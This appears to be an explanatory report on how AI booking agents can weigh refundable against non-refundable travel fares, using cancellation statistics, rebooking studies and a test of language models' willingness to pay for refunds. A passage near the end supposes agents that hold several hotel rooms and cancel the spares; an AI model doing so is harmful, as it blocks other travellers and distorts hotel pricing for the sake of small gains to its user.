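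Gallego and Şahin show in *Revenue Management with Partially Refundable Fares* that selling options on seats earns the airline significantly more than starting with low prices and raising them, and that the options make the best use of seats for buyers and seller together. In their summary of the results in *Service Engineering*, Gallego and Stefanescu (2010) write that partially refundable fares can significantly increase revenue over even the best mix of non-refundable and fully refundable seats, and that the airline can use the prices to decide how to share the gain with passengers. In a related model of two competing providers, both choose partially refundable fares, which may help explain why cancellation fees are so common.

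The seller chooses the terms, and more flexible terms do not always leave the airline and its passengers better off overall. Scott simulated a gentler fee schedule for one airline's middle ticket class and found that passengers gained less than the airline lost. Removing the US 24-hour rule in the simulation raised the airline's revenue, but passengers lost more than the airline gained.

Sellers can also have an incentive to set cancellation fees too high. *Pricing the Right to Renege in Search Markets* (Faltings, 2024) studies a broker that matches truckers with loads and penalises cancellations by making future jobs harder to win. In simulations, dropping this penalty slightly raised both the broker's profit and overall welfare. Replacing it with the most profitable cash fee raised the broker's profit by 155% but cut the truckers' welfare by 42% and overall welfare by 13%. Like an airline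 or hotel, the broker collects the fee whenever someone cancels, so it has a reason to set the fee above its own costs.

### Present premiums and their break-even probabilities

Good recent data on premiums are scarce, and most published figures are rough ranges from travel writers and sellers. Wessler's *Refundable Ticket or Travel Insurance* (2026) reports that refundable air fares sometimes cost nearly double the standard fares. An undated guide from Iberia puts them 50% to 100% or more above non-refundable fares, so the 2006 average would be at the bottom of that range. Elliott Confidential's *The hidden reason your trip is suddenly nonrefundable*, also undated, reports that the price gap for flights has been shrinking. It calls the saving on non-refundable hotel rooms negligible and puts the saving on prepaid car hire at 10% at most.

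The table converts these premiums into break-even probabilities, assuming no cancellation fee on the refundable booking. The hotel discount of 5% is an illustration.

| Offer | Refundable price if the cheap one is $100 | Break-even with no credit | Break-even if a credit is worth half the cheap price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US fare gap in 2006 | $151 | 34% | 50% |
| Refundable flight at double the price | $200 | 50% | 67% |
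| Prepaid car hire at 10% off | $111 | 10% | 18% |
| Non-refundable hotel room at 5% off | $105 | 5% | 10% |

An agent should use actual quotes where it can, and compare fares that differ in the flexibility the user needs. *Fare Types*, from the airline Neos, lists three economy options. Promo gives no refund and charges €150 per person per flight for a change, plus any fare difference. Relax also gives no refund but has no change fee. Freedom is fully refundable. The price difference between Promo and Freedom therefore covers both the right to a refund and the right to change without a fee. A user who might reschedule the trip but won't cancel it probably needs only Relax.

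Hotel premiums may also respond slowly to changes in risk. If the premium remains the same as check-in approaches, flexibility becomes a worse buy, because the guest has less time left to change plans. Lacetera (2024), in *Sticky price for declining risk*, argues that hotels that limit flexibility in ways that rely on guests' biases can sometimes benefit customers by expanding the market. Lacetera also quotes Booking.com's advice that hotels offer both kinds of rate to appeal to a wide range of customers, which is close to a description of screening.

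### Buying cancellation cover separately

A user can also buy the cheap fare and insure it. Ordinary trip insurance pays only for listed causes, such as illness, but optional cancel-for-any-reason cover also pays when the user changes their mind. According to Seven Corners' *Can I Cancel My Flight and Still Get a Refund?*, it repays up to 75% of the non-refundable cost of a trip. Executive Flyers, a travel website, gives a range of 50% to 75% and adds that the traveller must cancel at least two days before departure.

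The same method gives the most the conference user should pay for such a policy, assuming the ordinary part repays the full $300 if they fall ill and the extra repays $225 if they cancel for another reason. Illness has a 10% chance, so covering it is worth $30. A rejected talk has a 20% chance, and the user would then gain $75 by giving up a trip worth $150 to collect $225, so that cover is worth $15. The whole policy is therefore worth $45. At half that price, it would be a better choice than either the $300 seat alone or the refundable one. At $60, the user should not buy it.

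Travel insurance becomes more attractive when the user has prepaid for several things. Wessler points out that a refundable ticket protects only the fare, leaving hotels, tours and deposits at risk. The agent should therefore compare the price of one policy for the whole trip with the total extra cost of making each part refundable, and allow for the share that the policy doesn't repay.

### When the cheapest booking is the better buy

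For flights, the cheap fare is usually the better buy. When a refundable fare costs at least 50% more, it is worth buying only if the user has at least a one-in-three chance of cancelling. That chance must be even higher if cancelling the cheap fare leaves a usable credit. The main exceptions are users waiting for a decision that could end the trip, such as a visa, a job offer or a conference acceptance.

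With hotels and car hire, the cheapest price is more often the worse choice. A guest who saves $5 on a $100 room loses $95 if they cancel, so the saving is worthwhile only if they are at least 95% sure of going. Scott cites industry reports that put the average hotel cancellation rate as high as 40% in recent years. That figure overstates the risk for most guests, since people cancel more readily when it's free, but even a 10% chance of cancelling would justify paying the extra $5. The agent should book the non-refundable room only if the user's plans are nearly certain or the discount is unusually large.

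The rule for air fares may not hold for tickets bought in the last week before departure. In 2006, the premium for a refundable ticket fell sharply in that week. If it still does, the user may be able to get a refundable seat for a few dollars more. The 24-hour rule doesn't protect bookings made this late, so the agent should check the refundable price before it buys the cheapest seat.

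## Estimating the chance that plans will change

With no credit, the break-even probability of cancelling is 23% for the conference flight and 10% for the hotel room. A user who says "book the cheapest" hasn't said how likely they are to cancel, so the agent has to estimate this to compare it with the break-even figure. It can start from how often other travellers cancel, then adjust for what it knows about this user.

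### How often travellers cancel

Most recent hotel figures come from companies that sell booking software. One of them, Profitroom, analysed a 2025 sample of more than four million confirmed reservations, plus the cancelled ones from the same hotels. Guests cancelled 19.3% of bookings made through online agencies and 12.0% of those made directly with the hotel, according to Hotel Speak's *As 2027 European Trips Go on Sale* (2026). Profitroom sells software for direct bookings, so it gains if agency bookings look unreliable. But Hospitality Today's *The booking window is not a commitment. It's a placeholder* (2026) reports that another company, Cloudbeds, found a similar gap for the same year.

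Guests also cancel more when they book further ahead:

| Bookings in 2025 | Cancelled, online agency | Cancelled, direct |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudbeds, worldwide | 21.8% | 10.6% |
| Profitroom, seven markets | 19.3% | 12.0% |
| Poland, 31 to 90 days ahead | 33.3% | 17.5% |
| Poland, 91 to 180 days ahead | 43.6% | 21.7% |
| Poland, more than 180 days ahead | 47.6% | 25.7% |
| UK, at least 180 days ahead | 28.0% | 14.6% |

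Some of these cancellations have little to do with a change of plans. In Poland, half of the guests who cancelled a direct booking did so within about a day of making it. Many of them had probably made a mistake or found a better room. An agent that checks the dates and compares hotels before it books should expect fewer such cancellations.

Good data on air tickets are older. Iliescu, Garrow and Parker (2006), in *A Hazard Model of U.S. Airline Passengers' Refund and Exchange Behavior*, studied 234,370 tickets for 2004 departures in eight US markets. Passengers got refunds on 1.3% of the tickets and exchanged 1.2%. Airlines' booking records often show cancellation rates of 30% or more, but Iliescu and colleagues suggest that these records also include seats that travellers reserved while still searching and never paid for. An agent that pays when it books should therefore ignore the 30%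 figure.

The ticket figures are probably too low for the agent's purpose, though, because they leave out changes on the day of departure. They also miss travellers who abandon a ticket that carries no refund or credit, since those travellers have no reason to tell the airline. Scott's 12% cancellation rate, which covers several ticket types, is a better starting point for flights.

A hazard model estimates the chance that something happens on a given day if it hasn't happened yet. In this one, passengers became more likely to refund or exchange a ticket as departure approached. The daily odds of cancelling were about twice as high for passengers who bought in the last two weeks as for those who bought 60 to 90 days ahead. Early buyers were still more likely to cancel overall, as in the hotel data, because they had many more days on which to do it. When the model's daily chances are added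 up, a ticket bought 75 days ahead was roughly twice as likely to be cancelled as one bought 10 days ahead.

### Whose cancellation rate to use

People with uncertain plans are more likely to buy refundable bookings. The cancellation rate for those bookings therefore overstates how likely plans are to change for a typical user, including one who asked only for the cheapest option.

Suppose half of all travellers have firm plans and a 5% chance of cancelling, while the other half have uncertain plans and a 25% chance. If 80% of the uncertain group and 20% of the firm group choose refundable tickets, buyers of refundable tickets cancel 21% of the time and buyers of non-refundable ones 9%. The average for all travellers is 15%.

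The natural starting point is 15% for a user who asked for the cheapest flight without seeing the two fares, because they haven't yet chosen between them. A user who saw both prices and still chose the cheap one is more like the 9% group.

Different booking channels also attract different travellers. Hospitality Today argues that guests who book through online agencies choose them partly for easy cancellation, and that many are only holding a room while they keep looking. Some cancel to rebook at a lower price. An agent that books through an online agency only because the room is $4 cheaper there doesn't make its user almost twice as likely to cancel.

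The choice of starting cancellation rate matters most for hotels, because the break-even probability is usually close to those rates. Lacetera examined about 25 million room postings from some 3,500 hotels and found premiums of roughly 10% to 15% of the refundable price. If a traveler who cancels the cheap booking gets nothing back, the break-even probability is also 10% to 15%. An agent that starts from the 20% cancellation rate for online agencies would nearly always pay for flexibility, while one that starts from the 11% or 12% rate for direct bookings would often take the cheap room.

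### How hotels predict cancellations

Hotels want to predict cancellations so they can set prices, plan staffing and contact guests who seem likely to cancel. In *Navigating uncertainty*, Silvestre, Antonio and Carrasco (2026) built prediction models from 670,343 bookings at two city hotels and two resorts in Portugal. Before the pandemic, guests cancelled or didn't show up for about 14% of bookings at one resort and more than 40% at each city hotel.

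The models used information that a hotel has on file: how far ahead the guest booked, the arrival date, the number of nights, any special requests, whether the guest had cancelled before, and whether children or a group were coming. They also used the price relative to similar bookings, since guests who pay more than others for a similar room tend to cancel more often. The most important input was how far ahead the guest booked.

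The method, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Silvestre and colleagues trained it on two-thirds of the pre-pandemic bookings and used the remaining third to tune and check it. On that third, the area under the curve ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 across the four hotels. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen cancelled booking a higher risk score than one that went ahead, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

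A good ranking is less useful to an agent than to a hotel, which can phone the riskiest 50 guests without knowing any guest's exact chance of cancelling. An agent has to compare one user's chance with a break-even probability. At the resort with the lowest cancellation rate, training counted each cancelled booking about six times as heavily as a completed one. This helps the model find cancellations but inflates its scores, so an agent couldn't read a score of 50% as a 50% chance. Only 31% of the bookings that this model flagged were cancelled.

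The models also leave out the type of deposit, because it varied from hotel to hotel, so they can't separate the effect of a guest's uncertain plans from the effect of easy refund terms. *Bayesian Analysis of Hotel Booking Cancellations* (2025) lists deposit type, earlier cancellations and booking channel among the inputs that could substantially improve its predictions.

Old data can mislead when conditions change abruptly. All four Portuguese hotels had months during the pandemic in which guests cancelled every booking. Silvestre and colleagues found that models retrained on more recent data ranked bookings better than models trained only on earlier years. An agent should give less weight to its usual base rate if a strike, an epidemic or a storm threatens the trip.

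### What a user's agent can see

A user's agent may have much more information about the user, including the reason for the trip, than a hotel has about any one of its thousands of guests.

An unconfirmed meeting is probably the most useful sign that plans may change. If the user is flying to see a client who has replied "that week should work", the whole trip depends on the client confirming. The agent should look for the date by which the client will confirm and check that the refund deadline is later.

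For visas, the agent also has to estimate how likely a refusal is and when the decision will come. Some governments publish refusal rates by nationality, which the agent can use as a starting estimate. The risk of refusal is close to zero for a user who already holds a valid visa.

Calendar conflicts are harder to interpret because some matter much more than others, and counting them would treat them all as equal. The user will probably miss a weekly team meeting that overlaps with the trip, but if the trip overlaps with a sister's wedding, the user will almost certainly change the trip, or the agent has the wrong dates.

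Travelling companions can raise or lower the estimate. In the data from Iliescu and colleagues, two people on one booking had 57% lower daily odds of cancelling than someone travelling alone, and groups of three or more had 70% lower odds. A Saturday-night stay lowered the odds by 23%. These patterns probably reflect holidays, which people cancel less often than business trips, so an agent that already knows the purpose of the trip shouldn't apply the full reduction. If two friends will only go together, and each has an independent 6% chance of dropping out, the trip has a nearly 12% chance of being cancelled, which is enough to justify the refundable hotel room.

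The agent can use past cancellations to estimate how often a user's plans change, but it should count every trip the user dropped, including those they never cancelled. A user who always buys non-refundable tickets may have skipped several trips without cancelling one. The agent should also leave out bookings that the user cancelled only to switch to a better deal.

### From a base rate to a personal estimate

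Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to a client meeting, and the fares are again $300 and $390. The cheaper fare gives no credit if the user cancels, and the trip is worth nothing if the meeting doesn't happen. The agent starts with the 12% base rate for air travel.

The user has dropped one of their last 20 trips, or 5%. Twenty trips are too few to rely on alone, so the agent can treat the base rate as 25 more trips, three of which the user dropped. That makes four dropped trips out of 45, or about 9%. The figure of 25 is a judgement about how much travellers differ. If they were much alike, the base rate would deserve more weight.

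The calendar shows the meeting as tentative. Suppose the agent's provider knows from earlier trips that users had a tentative meeting in their calendar for 60% of the trips they later cancelled and 15% of those that went ahead. A tentative meeting is then four times as common for cancelled trips, so it multiplies the odds of cancelling (the chance of cancelling divided by the chance of not cancelling) by four. The odds rise from 4:41 to 16:41, which is a probability of 28%.

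The agent should now buy the refundable seat. The result depends heavily on the multiplier, which is the least certain number in the calculation:

| Effect of the tentative entry | Chance of cancelling | Cheaper fare on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 9% | non-refundable, by $55 |
| Doubles the odds | 16% | non-refundable, by $26 |
| Triples the odds | 23% | non-refundable, by $2 |
| Quadruples the odds | 28% | refundable, by $19 |
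| Multiplies the odds by six | 37% | refundable, by $54 |

If the agent assumes a multiplier of four and the true value is two, it buys the wrong ticket and costs the user $26 on average. If the true value is three, the mistake costs $2. The agent therefore needs to know whether the signal is weak or strong, but not the precise multiplier.

An error in the base rate can also change the agent's choice. If the agent had started from the 19.3% for online agency hotel bookings, it would have estimated 13% instead of 9% before looking at the calendar. It would still choose the cheap fare for the flight. But for the room, where the break-even is 10%, it would choose the $200 refundable rate over the $180 nonrefundable one. If the true chance is 9%, that choice costs about $2 more on average.

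Counting the same evidence twice is a more serious error. The agent might also find an email in which the client promises to confirm next week, but this reflects the same uncertainty that made the calendar entry tentative. If the agent multiplies the odds by four again, its estimate rises from 28% to 61%, although it has learned almost nothing new.

### How far to trust the user's own estimate

The user may know things that aren't on their calendar, such as a job offer they expect or a parent's poor health. But people seem to be much better at knowing such facts than at working out how those facts should affect a choice made in advance.

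Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty*, asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and were offered a cheap holiday in Hawaii. They could buy it now, decline it, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the price open for two days. Among students told they had passed, 54% bought the holiday, as did 57% of those told they had failed. Among those who would learn the result within the two days, 32% bought it and 61% paid the $5.

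The exam result barely changed how many students wanted the holiday, yet most of those who didn't know their result would pay to wait for it. Different students answered each version, so some may have wanted the holiday only if they passed, or only if they failed, and for them waiting made sense. Tversky and Shafir suggest that people are often reluctant to think through each outcome while they are uncertain. They found that choices became consistent once people knew what they would prefer in each case.

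The holiday result has been replicated. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2021 study by Ziano and colleagues that found a somewhat larger effect than the original (0.30 against 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1). The study did not reproduce a companion result about gambles.

Gorji, Donkers and Dellaert (2024), in *A behavioral option value model of consumer product set choice*, measured how much extra people would give up for flexibility. In four experiments, about 2,000 US participants chose between health insurers before they knew how many physical therapy sessions they would need. Gorji and colleagues first estimated what each clinic was worth to participants in each case, then calculated how much the freedom to pick a clinic later should add. Participants gave this freedom 3.9 to 8.1 times its proper weight. In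 one illustration, they would pay $13 for a second in-network clinic when the added choice was worth $0.50.

Participants in one experiment were told that one of two outcomes had a 10% chance, but they chose as if it had a 48% chance. When the two outcomes were equally likely, their choices matched the true odds.

These were hypothetical choices about health insurance, and some of the desire for flexibility that the model measured may have been a simple liking for larger networks. If travellers behaved similarly, though, the effect would be large. A user with a 10% chance of cancelling a trip that would then be worthless should pay up to $39 for the right to a $390 refund. If they gave the refund 3.9 times its proper weight, they would pay up to about $152 and would accept the $90 premium.

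Hotel prices suggest that some travellers overestimate their chance of cancelling. Lacetera calculates that if the chance is between 2% and 8%, ordinary risk aversion would support a premium of only about €4 to €18 for a refundable room. The estimated premium at French four-star hotels never fell below €25. A model that includes travellers who overestimate fits the prices better. This evidence is indirect, since Lacetera infers travellers' beliefs from prices.

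The agent should therefore rely on the user for facts more than for probabilities. If a user estimates a 30% chance of cancelling but can name only illness as a possible cause, the estimate is probably too high. The agent can learn more by asking whether the client has confirmed the meeting and whether the user would still travel if it were cancelled. The agent should also be cautious about copying past purchases, because a user's habit of buying refundable tickets may reflect a similar overestimate. It should still not overrule a user who explicitly asks for a refundable booking.

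### The privacy cost of a better estimate

Most of the useful signals are in calendars and email, which also hold medical appointments, job interviews and messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them. Reading calendars and email often brings little benefit. With the numbers above, the agent would find a tentative meeting for 19% of this user's trips and save an average of $19 on each of those by switching to the refundable fare. It would buy the cheap seat for the other trips anyway, so reading the calendar saves an average of less than $4 per flight. The same calculation gives about $7 for the hotel room.

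The agent can get most of this benefit with much less access. It needs to see only the entry for this trip and whether the user has marked it as tentative, not a year of email. It can discard the details once it has made the estimate.

The agent should also keep the estimate from the seller. An airline that knew this user had a 28% chance of cancelling could charge them more for the refundable seat.

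Even the agent's explanation of its fare choice can reveal something private. If an employer pays for the trip, a note like "refundable fare chosen because of your hospital appointment" could end up in an expense report. "Refundable fare chosen because plans may change" would be enough.

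## Using the right after booking: cancelling, rebooking and missed deadlines

A refundable booking saves the user money only if somebody cancels it in time. If everyone forgets, the user has paid extra for nothing.

People usually cancel because they no longer plan to travel. A user who still plans to travel may also want to cancel if the price has fallen, because they can book the same room again for less. An agent that tracks deadlines and prices can therefore get more value from a refundable booking than a person who doesn't think about it again until the trip.

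### What rebooking adds

Suppose a room costs $200 with free cancellation or $185 with no refund, and there is a 5% chance that the trip falls through and the room becomes worthless to the user. The right to cancel is then worth 5% of $200, or $10, which is less than the $15 premium.

Suppose there is also a 25% chance that the refundable rate drops to $170 before the deadline. The user can then rebook at $170, cancel the $200 booking and save $30. This saves money only if they take the trip, since a user who cancels pays nothing at either price. Rebooking therefore adds 95% of 25% of $30, or about $7. The total is about $17, so the refundable room is now the better buy.

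That result depends on how reliably somebody uses the right:

| How the user or agent handles the booking | Value of the right | Better room |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every cancellation and price drop | $17.13 | refundable, by $2.13 |
| Catches nine in ten of each | $15.41 | refundable, by $0.41 |
| Always cancels in time but never checks prices | $10.00 | non-refundable, by $5.00 |
| Catches half of each | $8.56 | non-refundable, by $6.44 |

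The refundable room is worth buying only if somebody uses the right to cancel at least 88% of the times it is needed. When an agent estimates that rate, it should count only the tracking it will do. If its work ends with the purchase, or it has no permission to cancel, it should assume a busy person's success rate.

The chance of a price drop matters just as much. Even with perfect tracking, that chance has to be at least about 18% to justify this premium. An agent without price history for the hotel shouldn't assume it is that high.

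Being able to rebook when the fare drops can also change the choice of flight. For the conference trip, the right to a refund was worth $87 and cost $90. If there is a 20% chance that the refundable fare falls by $40, and a 70% chance that the user travels, rebooking adds $5.60 to the value of that right and makes the refundable fare slightly better. The advantage shrinks if the cheap fare would also give the user a credit when the price falls.

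A user may be able to recover the premium even if prices stay the same. Suppose the user's plans are firm just before the deadline, and the hotel still sells the non-refundable room for $185. The agent can then switch to that room and save $15, giving up only a right to cancel that is about to expire. The agent can't count on this, because the hotel may have withdrawn the cheap rate or sold out.

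Before switching bookings, the agent should check that the new one has the same room type, meals and cancellation deadline. It should usually make the new booking before it cancels the old one, since the last room might sell in between. The user's card may then have both charges on it for a few days.

### Missed deadlines

Free cancellation typically ends 24 to 72 hours before check-in, and hotels often state the deadline in their own local time, as Daily Passport points out. If a Tokyo hotel's deadline is 11:59 p.m. on Tuesday, a user in New York who waits until Tuesday evening will miss it, because in winter the deadline falls at 9:59 that morning in New York.

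In 2017, Hilton and Marriott moved their cancellation deadlines earlier. The penalty for missing one was usually the price of one night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Canceling a hotel reservation is getting tougher at Hilton and Marriott* (2017), so a guest who had booked a single night could lose the whole price of the stay.

An agent can avoid most of these losses with simple record-keeping. When it books, it should convert the deadline to the user's time zone and schedule a check a day or so before it. It should keep the hotel's confirmation of any cancellation in case the refund doesn't arrive. It should not cancel a trip just because a meeting has disappeared from the user's calendar, since a user who arrives to find no room may lose much more than $200.

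Some sellers don't let an outside agent do this work. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) reports that United's ban on AI agents also covers changing or servicing a ticket, even if a person approves what the agent does. United has also reserved the right to cancel reservations that break the rule, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026). For a United ticket, the agent should remind the user of the deadline and leave the cancellation to them.

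### How much rebooking happens

*Cancel, rebook, save* (Kmiecik and Antonio, 2026) provides the best measurement of rebooking. Its data began as 2,223,024 reservations from 2022 to 2024 at 628 Portuguese properties that used the same reservation software. Guests or intermediaries had cancelled about 12% of the 1,973,137 reservations left after duplicates and implausible entries were removed.

Kmiecik and Antonio looked for cancellations with a cheaper replacement booking. The replacement had to be for the same property, arrival date and number of guests, and made within one minute of the cancellation. If several bookings matched, they kept the one closest in time.

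They found 18,519 rebookings, or 0.94% of reservations and about 7.5% of cancellations. In 52% of them, the new booking came before the cancellation. The average price fell from €132 to €110 a night, or 17%, which is close to the 15% drop in the example above. Nearly half of the rebookings came within a week of the original booking, and about 80% within a month. An agent that checks prices only as the deadline approaches would therefore miss many chances to rebook at a lower price.

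The original bookings were worth €7.66 million and their replacements €6.42 million, so rebooking reduced revenue by €1.24 million. That is less than 0.2% of the value of all the reservations. The losses were uneven, and one hotel in the Azores lost more than €60,000.

The 0.94% share is probably too low. A one-minute window mainly catches automated rebooking, because a person takes longer to compare prices and fill in a form. The method also misses guests who cancel and book a different, cheaper hotel. But the data don't include room types, cancellation terms or customer identities. Some of the matches may be guests who moved to a smaller room or gave up the right to a refund.

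The hotels may have lost more or less than €1.24 million. Cancellation fees may have offset some of the loss, and the price cuts may have attracted new guests, but the figure leaves out the cost of processing the extra bookings. An agent can't use the study to estimate how likely a price drop is, because the study counts only the drops that somebody used.

Guests did not receive all of the savings. Consumer services such as Pruvo and HotelSlash offer automatic rebooking, and others sell the same service to travel intermediaries. Kmiecik and Antonio write that in many situations a travel agent rebooks at the lower price and keeps the difference. An AI agent's provider could do the same, so users should check who keeps the difference.

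Kmiecik and Antonio suggest that hotels limit late price cuts, for example to 10–15% in the two weeks before arrival unless occupancy is low. Hotels could offer larger discounts only to members or app users, or only on non-refundable rooms. They could give a credit or a free breakfast to a guest who finds a lower price, and check that other websites don't undercut their own. Where each rebooking is expensive, Kmiecik and Antonio recommend earlier deadlines and clearer penalties. They also propose that the reservation system flag bookings that seem likely to be rebooked, and that hotels run experiments to test which measures work.

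If hotels adopt these ideas, an agent that looks only at public prices will see fewer drops. It would need to search with the user's memberships and decide whether a non-refundable discount is worth losing the right to cancel.

### Agents that hold several bookings

Free cancellation also lets a user hold rooms they may never need. Travelers did this before AI agents existed. A writer for The Points Guy, a travel website, described having hotels booked in three cities for the same Saturday because the destination was still undecided.

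Most people rarely do this, because it is tedious and they might forget to cancel. Trusted Agents' *Free Cancellation Was Built for Humans* (2026) predicts that software will have no such limits. An agent told to minimise price and maximise flexibility would book early, keep shopping, book better options as they appear and cancel the rest shortly before the deadline. Trusted Agents, an advisory firm that sells help with this problem, offers no evidence that agents already behave this way, but the incentive exists wherever an extra booking is free.

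Suppose three hotels have 100 rooms each, and 100 users each have an agent that holds one room at every hotel. All 300 rooms are booked, although the users will occupy only 100 of them. No other traveller can book a room until the agents release 200 of them at the deadline.

The hotels also misread demand. A manager who sees rooms filling early may raise prices or stop selling through some websites, and then have to resell the cancelled rooms at short notice. If the manager cuts prices to fill them, agents rebook their remaining reservations at the lower rate. Hotels that predict cancellations from past bookings would probably do so badly at first, because those bookings were made by people who seldom held three rooms at once.

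### What sellers have done so far

Hotels were tightening their terms long before consumers had AI agents that could pay. In October 2015, Hilton's chief executive, Christopher Nassetta, told investors that people who cancelled and rebooked were trying to "game all our systems" (White, 2015). Hilton had already begun charging a full night for cancellations on the day of arrival.

In June 2017 Marriott moved its cancellation deadline from 24 to 48 hours before arrival. Marriott's *Updated Cancellation Policy Standard* (2017) set the deadline for most of its brands at 11:59 p.m. two days before arrival. Business Travel News reported that Hilton followed in July, with a 72-hour deadline in some high-demand markets, and that InterContinental then replaced same-day cancellation with a 24-hour deadline. In August, Marriott's chief executive said the company hadn't seen much of a backlash.

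Marriott said it made the change because of last-minute cancellations, and that it would give managers more time to adjust. Skift (2017) thought it would also discourage travellers from booking several rooms for different scenarios. Meeting Pages' *Hilton's & Marriott's 48-Hour Cancellation Policies* cites an analysis by the rebooking company Tripbam, which found that corporate travellers cancelled or changed 4.9% of reservations within 48 hours of check-in, and that a penalty would average $179. That comes to about $9 per booking, but only part of it is due to the 2017 change, because Marriott and Hilton already penalised cancellations in the last 24 hours.

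As of early December 2026, no major hotel chain appears to have changed its cancellation terms because of AI agents. United's ban is the clearest response to agents from a travel company, but the airline's stated reasons are security and federal rules, not rebooking. Cross also reports two commercial reasons: United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, doesn't want agents to come between the airline and its customers, and he has complained about the cost of flight searches by bots.

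Agents may take over price tracking before they take over purchases. In a survey that Duff on Hospitality Law reported in 2026, 42% of respondents were comfortable with AI tracking prices, but only 8% with AI making the booking. Even without consumer agents, the rebooking rate in Portugal rose from 0.67% in 2022 to 1.09% in 2024.

If agents start to rebook often or hold several rooms, the 2017 changes suggest that hotels would likely respond by setting earlier deadlines. Hotels could also take a deposit, limit how often a customer can cancel and rebook, or charge more for refundable rooms. Even a $5 non-refundable deposit would discourage an agent from holding three rooms, and it would cost a guest with one booking and firm plans nothing if the hotel deducted it from the bill.

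Sellers could also charge separately for holding a price, as the travel app Hopper already does for flights. Its Price Freeze locks in a fare for a fee and covers increases of up to $300 per traveller, according to *KAYAK AI and Hopper Upgrades Cut Travel Costs* (Chen, 2026).

### The effect on other travellers

When few people rebook, each saves money at little cost to anyone else. In the Portuguese sample, rebooking saved guests about €0.63 per reservation, averaged over all reservations. If agents rebooked a quarter of all stays at the same average saving of €67, the average would rise to about €17 per reservation, or nearly 5% of the average booking, which hotels would be unlikely to ignore.

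In the example of the $200 room, rebooking costs the hotel about $7 per refundable booking. If the hotel adds that to the premium, flexibility costs $22 instead of $15. A traveller with no agent and a 10% chance of cancelling would gain from the refundable room at a $15 premium, since the right is worth $20 to them, but not at $22. Users with agents don't benefit either, because the right is worth only $17 to the user in the example.

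Frequent rebooking can also discourage price cuts. Suppose a hotel has 40 refundable bookings at $200 and could fill six empty rooms by cutting the price to $170. The new guests would bring in $1,020. But if agents rebooked all 40 existing reservations at the lower price, the hotel would lose $1,200, so it keeps the price at $200 and the six rooms stay empty.

An agent can also help other travellers by cancelling as soon as the user's trip falls through, which gives the hotel longer to resell the room. Once the user is sure they won't go, they gain nothing by waiting until the deadline. Reliable reminders should also mean fewer rooms stand empty because a guest forgot to cancel.

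An agent should rebook when the same room becomes cheaper, because the user paid for a right to cancel for any reason and the hotel can account for this when it sets the premium. Holding several rooms is harder to justify. It makes sense if the user is undecided between two cities, as long as the agent releases the spare room once they choose. An agent shouldn't hold three rooms in one city in case a better deal appears, because the benefit to its user is small and other travellers may be unable to find a room in the meantime.

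A company whose agents book for millions of people has a further reason for restraint. One traveller holding three rooms has no effect on hotel policy, but if the agents held three rooms for every user by default, hotels might end free cancellation. The company's own users would then lose the flexibility the agents were trying to get them.

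## How language models choose between refundable and non-refundable bookings

An agent that knows the flexibility premium and the chance of cancelling can choose between bookings with simple arithmetic. Most agents run on language models, though, and a model given only two rooms and their prices may not do the arithmetic. Researchers have begun to use models' choices to estimate how much extra each would pay for the right to cancel. These amounts differ widely between models, and a sentence about the user can multiply them or reduce them to zero.

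### A test with 240 pairs of rooms

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) offered hotel rooms in Hong Kong to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The rooms differed in view, floor, minibar, access to the hotel's club, use of a smartphone, price, and whether the guest could cancel for a refund up to 24 hours ahead. Prices ran from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night in steps of HK$400. These features combine to make 480 different rooms, which Reusens and colleagues paired at random into 240 choices.

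The researchers told each model that it was assisting a user who relied on it to make all their decisions. The model could answer only A or B, so it couldn't ask questions, and it had no information about how firm the user's plans were.

Two rooms usually differed in several ways at once, so a single choice doesn't reveal the value of a refund. Reusens and colleagues therefore fitted a logit model, a standard way of estimating from many choices how much weight a chooser gives to each feature. Each room has a score U, which adds up its features multiplied by their weights. The chance of choosing room A is then

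exp(U_A) / (exp(U_A) + exp(U_B))

Willingness to pay for a refund is the price increase that exactly offsets what the refund adds to the score. Because the study measures features in standard deviations, the formula has to convert them back into dollars:

willingness to pay = (b_refund / b_price) × (σ_price / σ_refund)

Here b is the size of a weight and σ is a standard deviation. Gemini's weights were 5.14 for a refund and 13.25 for price. The standard deviations are 0.5 for a feature that a room either has or lacks, such as a refund, and about HK$566 for price. These values give HK$439 for Gemini. The same calculation gives HK$712 for GPT-4o and HK$1,616 for Llama.

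Reusens and colleagues compare these amounts with those of human guests. In a 2015 study, Masiero, Heo and Pan gave guests at a luxury hotel in Hong Kong similar choices. According to Revenue Hub's *PolyU Study Finds Room Attribute Preferences Key to Hotel Profit Maximisation*, 808 guests made six choices each, and on average they valued the option of a refund at HK$122 a night.

All three models overvalued the refund more than any other feature, putting it at between 3.6 and 13 times the guests' figure. But they would pay less than the guests for a harbour view. The guests valued refunds less than the view, the club, the minibar or the smartphone, while every model ranked refunds second only to the club.

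The weights also imply how often each model would take the refundable room if two rooms differed only in price and refund terms, and if the order of the rooms had no effect:

| Extra price of the refundable room | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HK$400 | 71% | 85% | 93% |
| HK$800 | under 1% | 38% | 85% |
| HK$1,200 | under 1% | 6% | 71% |
| HK$1,600 | under 1% | 1% | 51% |

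Gemini comes close to following a fixed cut-off. Llama would still choose the refundable room about half the time at the largest price difference tested, where that room costs twice as much as the non-refundable one.

### What the amounts imply about cancelling

The break-even formula can convert Reusens and colleagues' figures into chances of cancelling, which they don't do themselves. Suppose the non-refundable room costs HK$2,400, the average price in the test, and the user gets nothing back if they cancel. Gemini would then pay at most HK$2,839 for the refundable room. That limit is right for a user with a 15% chance of cancelling, because the HK$439 difference is 15% of HK$2,839. The implied chance is 23% for GPT-4o, 40% for Llama and 5% for the guests.

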